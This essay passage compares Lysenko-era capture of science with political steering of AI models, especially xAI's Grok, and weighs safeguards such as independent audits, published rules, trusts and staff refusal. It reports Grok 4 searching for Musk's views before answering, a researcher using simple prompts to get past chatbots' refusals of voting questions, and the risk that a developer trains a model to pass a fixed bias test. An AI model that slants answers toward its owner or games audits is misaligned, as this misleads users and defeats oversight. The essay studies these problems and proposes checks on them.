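Grok is a useful test of whether a model is safe once governments leave it alone, because xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's political answers without any known government order. The test is imperfect because Musk has close ties to the government. He was advising President Trump when the first incident happened, and the Justice Department joined xAI's side in the company's 2026 lawsuit against Colorado over the state's AI law.

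In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped giving answers that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a former OpenAI employee at xAI for changing the prompt without approval. In May, an employee, again acting alone, added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the system prompt. Grok then brought up the subject when users asked about baseball.

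The changes that summer followed complaints from Musk. In June Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier, which several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. An update on 6 July told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if evidence supported them. According to Fortune (2025), a prompt from about two months earlier had only told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media.

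The New York Times measured the effect by putting 41 political questions to Grok under different system prompts xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the results. Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. It declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt, but named the left under the July one. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

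A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This is good evidence that the slant came from xAI's instructions and not from the underlying model.

Musk had some reason to think that Grok leaned left. According to The New Republic, the 10,000 Americans surveyed by Westwood and colleagues rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning of eight companies' models. But his corrections were crude. After the July update, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then restored permission for "politically incorrect" answers a week later. Musk also lacked full control over Grok, since it had called him "the top misinformation spreader on X".

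### What xAI's published prompts reveal

xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, which lets outsiders check some of its explanations. The prompt for Grok 4, which came out that July, looks even-handed. According to the text in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological steering, it let the model ignore users' demands for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". The study used this prompt as its neutral baseline.

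Yet on some controversial questions, Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering. Its reasoning on one question included "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the official prompt contained no instruction to do this. xAI said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" (Willison 2025 links to the published change).

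If xAI's explanation is right, nobody ordered this behaviour. Some scientists under Stalin and Hitler also adjusted their work to what they supposed the authorities wanted. A model has no career to protect, as they did, so only the result is similar. If there was no order, an auditor who reads the model's instructions can miss a bias towards its owner.

Grok also claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed users' manipulative prompts, and xAI changed the system prompt again, according to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*.

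### Newer evidence on Grok

In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American elections. It asked each question three times and insisted on one name. Among answers that chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, as 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. These percentages exclude more than 300 refusals by each model. Convovo used the developer interfaces, but the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, who worked on the study, got similar recommendations from the apps by using simple prompts to get around the refusals.

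The two models seem to lean for different reasons. In a smaller test of 30 races without web search, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, but Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports Parikh's conclusion that GPT's preference is largely in its weights, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which sources it uses. Grok referred to a conservative Christian voting guide in 39% of its answers. Each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens, or pieces of text, that the researchers had not written and could not read. These may be political instructions, or they may describe the search tool.

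Some slants in xAI's products don't help Musk's side. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. The study used a classifier to estimate whether each sentence's author supported conservatives or liberals. In an earlier sample, 89% of Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, but Democratic ones did not shift on average.

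The politicians' own ideology explains this difference. The more conservative a politician's voting record, the more conservative their biography appears, and this relationship is about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies therefore lean further left than Wikipedia's for the most liberal Democrats and further right for the most conservative Republicans. There was no detectable extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent heavily. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They caution that their classifier cannot distinguish text that takes a side from text that describes one.

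Keeping the state out is therefore not enough to make a model even-handed. An owner can steer it, an employee can change it without permission, and training can give it a political lean that nobody is known to have intended. But Musk, Grok's owner, lacked the powers that made Lysenko so damaging. He could not stop other companies' models from giving different answers, and reporters could test Grok and publish what they found.

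State supervision would not necessarily fix private steering either. The New Republic found that the FTC's proposed statement on undisclosed ideological steering mentions xAI only once, in a footnote quoting its advertisement for a "truth-seeking AI companion". This supports the concern that officials would enforce the policy selectively, although a policy statement does not have to list offenders.

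### Lysenko's name in present-day politics

People on opposite sides of American politics accuse each other of repeating Lysenkoism. In 2021, *Anti-science kills* linked the Soviet purges to attacks on US biomedicine. In June 2026, Science-Based Medicine's *Lysenkoism 2.0* posts applied the term to the Trump administration's plans to weaken peer review and give political appointees the final decision on grants.

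Crease and Grimes apply the comparison to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines, cancelled nearly $500 million in mRNA vaccine contracts, and ordered the public health agency to revise its website to reflect his views on autism. The website order comes closest to capture, because an official overruled scientists in the field on a factual question. Cancelling the contracts could be an ordinary spending decision, unless he did it because he rejected the research findings.

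The other side applies the comparison to diversity policies. Krylov (2021), a quantum chemist who grew up in the Soviet Union, argued in *The Peril of Politicizing Science* that Western science faced growing ideological control and censorship in the name of social justice. Her examples, extracted in Why Evolution Is True's *Why ideology should not be injected into science* (2021), include schools that no longer call Newton's laws by his name. She also wrote that members of the scientific community enthusiastically imposed this censorship from below, as in the Soviet Union. She and a co-author restated the case in Quillette's *Academic Ideologues Are Corrupting STEM. The Silent Liberal Majority Must Fight Back* (2021). *Politicizing science funding undermines public trust in science* makes a related argument about diversity requirements in research grants.

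Krylov's point about pressure from below has good historical support, since Soviet scientists denounced colleagues and took their jobs. Her examples of renaming are much weaker, because students still learn the same laws of motion. Diversity conditions on public grants come closer to state capture because they involve the state's money, but they mostly affect who gets funded. They would amount to capture if funders rejected proposals because they disliked the likely findings. The Irish Times' *West in danger of repeating Soviet ideological assault on science* supports Krylov but describes the Western situation as only an "embryonic form" of the Soviet one.

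In *Science Is Political, and We Must Deal with It* (Ball, 2021), the science writer Philip Ball replied to Krylov that science has always been political, and that the real question is how to manage its political side so that science is most effective and beneficial. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which kinds of political influence are unacceptable.

Both sides also get the history wrong. Crease says Lysenko's influence was gone by 1953, but Lysenko held power for more than a decade after that. Grimes attributes his fall to a "coup by Soviet nuclear scientists", although it was the party that removed his protector, Khrushchev. The Irish Times piece says Soviet ideologues declared quantum mechanics and general relativity impure, but even the hostile resolution drafted for the cancelled 1949 physics conference would not have banned either. Both the piece and Grimes blame Lysenko for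 famines that had other main causes.

Borinskaya and colleagues describe recent attempts in Russia to present Lysenko as a genius and the August 1948 session as a purely scientific discussion.

A fair comparison with Lysenko should meet these conditions:

- Someone with state power, or its backing, overrules the people who work in the field.
- The dispute is about what is true, and not only about money, names, methods or uses.
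- People who publish contrary evidence risk losing their posts, funds or freedom.
- The writer gets the history right and says how much milder the present penalties are.
- The writer would apply the same test to a government they support.

By this test, China's control of what models say about Tiananmen is comparable in kind, though the penalties on companies are far milder. The US order on "woke AI" would qualify if officials used it to penalise accurate answers, but nobody has shown that they have. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was mainly about permitted uses and criticism of the government, so it resembles Oppenheimer's case more than Lysenko's.

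### A change that reaches every user at once

The largest difference between a captured science and a steered model is the number of people who must cooperate. To impose Lysenko's doctrine after August 1948, the Soviet authorities needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and some quietly withheld it. One edit to a system prompt changes the answers of every copy of a model that uses it. By xAI's own account, a single employee made such an edit without authorisation in February 2025. This suggests that political control of AI would be easier in one important respect, because a government would have to win over or replace far fewer people than Stalin's officials did, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

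Such a change could affect a growing number of people. Ball and Hackemann cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025. One model's answers can also spread to other models. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to Koch and Posztos. Since about April, Grokipedia has not reviewed users' suggested edits, so readers have had little chance to correct it.

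Using several companies' models gives some protection, but less if the models make the same mistakes. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI invented profiles of Japanese voters and asked which of eleven parties to choose. According to Stanford APARC, all five overwhelmingly recommended the Japan Communist Party for voters with left-leaning views, even though other parties held broadly similar positions on the issues tested. A voter who checked one model's advice against another's would have taken their agreement as confirmation. In the American elections, by contrast, GPT and Grok chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

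A company can also reverse a change quickly. xAI withdrew the instruction behind the Hitler answers within days, while Soviet students generally had to wait until after 1964 for genetics to return to the curriculum. Values that enter through pre-training are much harder to remove, however, and users cannot ask a company to reverse a change they have not noticed.

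## Which safeguards have held, and what they would be for AI

One edit can change every copy of a model, so safeguards for AI have to work before someone makes the edit or help outsiders notice it soon afterwards. Several arrangements slowed or stopped political control of science in the historical cases, and most have some counterpart in AI. Each comparison is an inference, because few of the AI counterparts have yet faced a determined government.

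### Self-governing bodies

The German Physical Society rejected Johannes Stark in 1933, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences rejected Lysenko's ally Nuzhdin in a secret ballot in 1964, although both candidates had political backing. Both societies gave way at other times. The German society pushed out its remaining Jewish members in 1938, and the Academy endorsed Lysenko's doctrine in August 1948. The Soviet agricultural academy, VASKhNIL, had little chance to resist, since the Politburo added Lysenko's supporters to its membership before its 1948 session.

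The nearest counterpart in AI is a board or trust that does not answer to a company's investors. The best-known example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The pseudonymous blogger loops reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the trust elects four of the company's seven directors and that the trustees choose their own successors. The trust can also block some company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

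Anthropic's stockholders and founders can limit the power of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a large majority of stockholders as a check on the trustees, and calls the arrangement a "modest experiment". In October 2026 Anthropic filed for a stock market listing. The filing gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, although the trust still controls most board seats, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

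Anthropic designed the trust mainly to resist investors, and it might protect less well against a government. Officials who wanted to change Claude's values would know which trustees and founders to pressure, whereas the Academy's secret ballot hid who had voted against Nuzhdin. A larger body that voted in secret on changes to a model's constitution would be more like the Academy, but no leading developer is known to have one.

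A standards body could also help by defining political slant for the whole industry, but only if it is independent of the government. China's standard for political answers, for example, came from state agencies, with the companies' help.

### Several patrons and employers

Soviet geneticists found shelter in physics and chemistry institutes that Lysenko did not run, but only in the mid-1950s, years after the dismissals of 1948. German theorists found protectors in industry and the armed forces. The protectors had their own purposes, which were often military.

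Commercial customers can protect an AI developer in the same way. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, while Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. Anthropic's revenue was lower when it refused the Pentagon's terms in February, but it did not depend on the Pentagon's business. Hegseth's order against "any commercial activity" with Anthropic threatened this protection because it would have made other customers choose between Anthropic and the military.

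Rival developers also protect users, who can check one chatbot's answer against another's. Open-weight models offer more protection, because nobody can remotely edit a copy that a user has downloaded. But the copy keeps whatever values it came with, so a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 keeps its censorship.

Rivalry did much less to preserve limits on military use. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to those Anthropic had refused, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies in agreements to use AI on classified networks (*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, EconoTimes, 2026). Competition weakened Anthropic because several suppliers wanted the same customer, whereas in the Soviet and German cases several patrons wanted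 the same few scientists.

### Foreign colleagues and audits from abroad

British and American criticism of Lysenko helped Soviet geneticists regain influence after the war, until the break with the West made contact with these critics count as evidence of disloyalty.

Researchers abroad can now test a model without an invitation. In May 2026, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues at the University of Zagreb put 70 political statements to seven American and Chinese models through ordinary commercial access for their paper *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*. They tested each model without a persona and with 12 different political personas set in the system prompt, such as a hardline social authoritarian. They repeated each test ten times, which gave 63,700 answers.

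The persona explained about 88% of the variation in the models' economic positions and 93% in their social positions, while differences between the models explained less than 3%. The persona figures are high partly because the team chose personas that covered the whole political range, and the models had to pick from five fixed answers. But a model with firm views of its own would have moved less, and none of the seven resisted the personas. The result also limits what any political audit can establish, since a score applies only to the instructions used in the test.

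A company can also close foreign auditors' accounts, and a government can dismiss their findings as hostile. Nor can these auditors access a version that a developer supplies only to officials. Hickok (2026) notes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that even Americans cannot see what such "government versions" contain or how agencies tested them.

### Tests that officials cannot fix

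Lysenko kept his position after vernalization failed, and an inspection counted against him only in 1965, after his protector had lost power. Failed tests changed policy more readily when the state itself wanted something that worked, such as a weapon.

The counterpart in AI is evaluation by people whom neither the developer nor the government can overrule. Such evaluation exists, but groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have concentrated much more on dangerous abilities and loss of control than on political slant. US purchasing rules do not provide independent evaluation of slant either. The White House's disclosure memo lets vendors evaluate themselves, and Hickok points out that it omits the independent evaluation that an earlier memo required for AI purchases generally. Users' reports of biased answers usually go only to the vendor. The final GSA clause lets agencies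 run their own tests, but officials choose them.

Evaluation also fails if the buyer ignores it. Hickok's organisation and others warned the White House budget office that Grok violated the order on neutral AI, citing Grok's claims about "white genocide" and its statements questioning the Holocaust death toll. The government kept expanding its use of Grok.

### An audit with invented numbers

Outsiders can learn a lot about a model from a simple audit of its answers. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on two invented parties, the Civic Party and the Farmers' Party. She writes 200 questions critical of each, in pairs with the same form. In one pair, she asks whether the Civic Party misled voters about the cost of a bridge and whether the Farmers' Party misled voters about the cost of a dam. The chatbot refuses to answer 12 of the questions about the Civic Party (6%) and 36 of those about the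 Farmers' Party (18%).

The gap is 12 percentage points. To estimate how far chance could have affected it, the auditor first treats the two sets as independent and calculates the standard error:

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

She multiplies this by 1.96 to get a margin of about 6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. Because the questions come in pairs, she can also check which pairs the refusals fell on. If the chatbot refused the twin of every Civic Party question it refused, the interval narrows to about 7.5 to 16.5 points. If it never refused both questions in a pair, the interval is slightly wider than the first.

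Every version of the interval is well above zero, so luck is a poor explanation. The chatbot really did refuse more of the criticism of the Farmers' Party, at least in the version, language and settings she tested. This conclusion would be weaker if she had compared twenty pairs of parties and published only the most striking result.

No one can tell from the numbers who caused the gap or whether anyone intended it. A ministry might have demanded it, or an employee might have added an instruction without permission. It might also be unintended, because questions that match in form can still differ in how risky they are to answer. For example, if the leader of the Farmers' Party is on trial, a filter meant to prevent libel might block questions that mention him.

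The audit also does not show whether the answers are right. All 164 of the chatbot's answers about the Farmers' Party could be false. A developer could close the gap by refusing 18% of both sets of questions, which would make the chatbot more even-handed but less useful. The developer could also replace the refusals with flattering answers, and an auditor who counted only refusals would record an improvement.

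With the developer's help, the auditor could run the same questions without the system prompt and filters. If the gap disappeared, she would know it probably came from the prompt or the filters. She would need emails, change records or witnesses to establish intent, and companies rarely hand these over voluntarily. Judge Lin could assess the Pentagon's motive because she had Michael's memo.

### Published rules

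Written rules did not protect Oppenheimer in 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission broke its own rules in revoking his security clearance. Those violations gave the Secretary of Energy grounds to cancel the decision in 2022, long after his death. The historical cases offer little other evidence on written rules as a safeguard.

AI developers have made more progress on publishing their rules than in most other areas. Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution, and xAI publishes system prompts for Grok along with some changes to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents its specification as a public framework for how models should behave. Publishing a rule lets readers notice when it changes and ask why.

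But publication doesn't stop a company from changing its rules. After staff protests in 2018, Google promised in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025, according to Nolan. Outsiders noticed because both versions were public, but they could not prevent the change.

Published rules can also be incomplete or differ from the ones a model follows. Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions although its published prompt contained no instruction to do so. Hickok found that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the document that normally describes a model's training and risks, and that the later card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". A change log would be more useful if it covered every version, including those for governments, and outsiders could confirm that the published text was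 the one in use.

### Courts and statutes

Under the two dictatorships, the law was mostly a tool of control. German officials dismissed Jewish scientists under a statute, and a Soviet court sentenced Vavilov to death. Statutes did more for scientists where legislators and judges were independent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took control of nuclear research away from serving military officers, but it did not protect advisers.

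The main evidence for AI is the Anthropic litigation, in which one court cancelled a designation as unlawful retaliation and another upheld a similar one. Judges can make officials give reasons and produce documents, but they work slowly and often defer to the government on national security. The First Amendment may also protect an owner who steers a model, so a court that blocks state control could leave users with no remedy against the owner.

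Statutes matter more now that military contracts allow AI use for "any lawful purpose", because the law sets the only firm limit. Nolan cites legal experts who say that US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyse it, which could amount to mass surveillance. A law against this would bind every agency and supplier, not just the one customer that a clause in Anthropic's contract bound. But no current US statute protects a developer from punishment for the values it trains into a model.

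### Refusal by staff

Resignations achieved little in Germany, where other physicists were ready to take the vacant posts. Szilard's petition never reached Truman, and the protest at Los Alamos did not save Oppenheimer's clearance. The younger American scientists who lobbied Congress in 1945 and 1946 did better, because they could speak openly to people with the power to change a bill.

In 2018, Google's staff successfully opposed the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

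The next large protest failed. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees sent Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter asking him to reject a deal for classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures.

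The contract affects how the model behaves as well as how it is used. It states that Google's technology is "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that if a technical safeguard blocked something lawful that the government wanted, Google would have to remove it. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI unit DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner blames people and institutions that "failed to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure".

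Nolan's sources give several reasons why the staff had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had made workers easier to replace. After Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, so organising was harder, and many employees did not know about the new contract. Managers could also point out that rivals had signed similar deals and that the government had punished the one company that refused.

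OpenAI's own Pentagon deal led to employee dissent, at least one senior resignation and customer boycotts of ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract appeared to guarantee some limits on domestic surveillance. Customers may have mattered as much as staff, since customers could leave at once.

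DeepMind employees in London have since tried to gain a formal right to protest. Fortune (2026) reported in May that two unions had asked Google to recognise them. Google declined to recognise them for bargaining on pay, hours and holiday but offered mediated talks (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's military contracts (Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026)).

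On 12 November the unions asked a British arbitration committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported on 1 December that a vote among about 1,200 staff was still to come. The organisers want a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that lets armies automate killing.

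Such a right would protect individuals better than a petition does. But even if the union wins the vote, it would have to persuade Google to bargain over more than pay, hours and holiday. Google could also move the disputed work to another office.

### Values chosen with public input

None of the authorities in the historical cases asked the public what a science should conclude. The closest they came was the August session of 1948, where agronomists and farm machinery operators sat among the scientists, but the party had approved the main speech beforehand. In 1969 the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder" of citizen participation, with staged events like this at the bottom, consultation higher up, and real power for citizens at the top.

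Public input into AI values began on a small scale with Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project in which Anthropic took part. Members of the public suggested principles and voted on them. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on a standard constitution, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) judges that the public's model performed at least as well as the other. The project showed that the method is technically workable, but not that a company would have to accept the result.

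OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger trial, with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's specification. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but less often on political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

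The 80% figure is hard to interpret because the ranking model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may explain its agreement with people. The process was consultation on Arnstein's ladder, since participants never voted on the specification itself and OpenAI chose the prompts, turned the rankings into proposals, and decided which to adopt, defer or reject. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant, and it acknowledges that the automated steps may weaken the process's legitimacy.

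*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious process for national AI models, with Denmark as its example. Citizens would suggest changes, and a committee would deliberate on them and mark each provision as settled, contested, or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, with a record of who supported each.

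This record would make capture easier to detect, because an auditor could see whether one group lost repeatedly across versions. The proposal also separates values from facts. In the Varren case, the constitution could mark the balance between public order and the right to strike as contested, but not the question of who fired first, because evidence could settle that.

In computer simulations, the process remained stable when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith. A government would attack the committee's good faith first, as the Politburo did at VASKhNIL. A public process therefore needs to protect whoever appoints the committee, and the simulations do not test that protection.

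### Ball and Hackemann's proposals

Ball and Hackemann want developers to open their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They note that the EU's AI Act already makes companies disclose training methods and data to the authorities. They acknowledge that disclosure fails when a company is beyond the law's reach or when the state itself is misusing the model. For those cases they propose standard public tests for suppressed information and political bias. The tests would need no cooperation from the developer, would cover many countries, and would look for authoritarian leanings as well as left-wing and right-wing ones.

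They next propose keeping many competing models available, since no single model can be fully neutral. They compare this with journalism, where readers can choose among newspapers. They also want schools to teach people how AI can censor and manipulate, citing evidence that even short lessons help people recognise misinformation. They want researchers to write more honestly about how others could misuse their work. One review of impact statements from a major AI conference found that most authors had treated the subject superficially.

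Competition has the best historical support of these proposals, although it did not preserve limits on military use. Public tests have a weaker record. They can expose a failure, but a government can ignore the result. A developer might also train a model to pass a fixed test without removing the bias. Disclosure to the authorities could even help a censor, who would learn which part of the training to change.

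Teaching users matters more for AI than it would have for genetics, because a chatbot's users often do not know that anything is missing. Soviet geneticists, by contrast, knew what was wrong with Lysenko's theory and lacked only the power to resist it. Ball and Hackemann leave out protection for employees who refuse or report an order. This is a serious omission, because most of the historical successes depended on particular people who could refuse and keep working.

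### Ranking the evidence

The safeguards below appear in order of how strong the evidence is that they have restrained political control, not how useful they might become.

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence | Did success depend on the state needing the scientists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several patrons and employers | Soviet genetics after 1955, German physics | Yes, largely |
| 2 | Self-governing bodies | The decisions of 1933 and 1964 | Not in 1933; partly in 1964 |
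| 3 | Courts and statutes | The 1946 Act, the California ruling | No |
| 4 | Collective refusal by staff | Google in 2018, the 1946 campaign | Google needed its engineers; Congress was open to persuasion |
| 5 | Tests officials cannot fix | The 1965 farm inspection | No; it depended on a change of leader |
| 6 | Foreign colleagues | Soviet genetics, 1945–47 | No; it depended on good relations with the West |
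| 7 | Published rules | The 2022 order on Oppenheimer | No |
| 8 | Public input | None against a determined government | Unknown |

Having several patrons ranks first because it protected research under two dictatorships. Courts rank below self-governing bodies because the Anthropic rulings conflict and the litigation continues. Tests rank only fifth, but a court or an academy will usually need their results to resist a false claim.

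Soviet geneticists found shelter in physics institutes, and German theorists received military patronage. Both safeguards succeeded only because the state needed the scientists involved. They protected the scientists' useful work more than their principles, since German physicists kept relativity even though they lost their Jewish colleagues.

AI developers are in a similar position, because governments want capable models but may not want their values. The Pentagon valued Claude highly but still excluded Anthropic, partly because other companies could supply a substitute. Individual engineers may also become easier to replace. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that automation was already reducing staff numbers across the industry and making internal protest harder. If AI systems do more of the work of building models, fewer people will be able to refuse an order to change a model.
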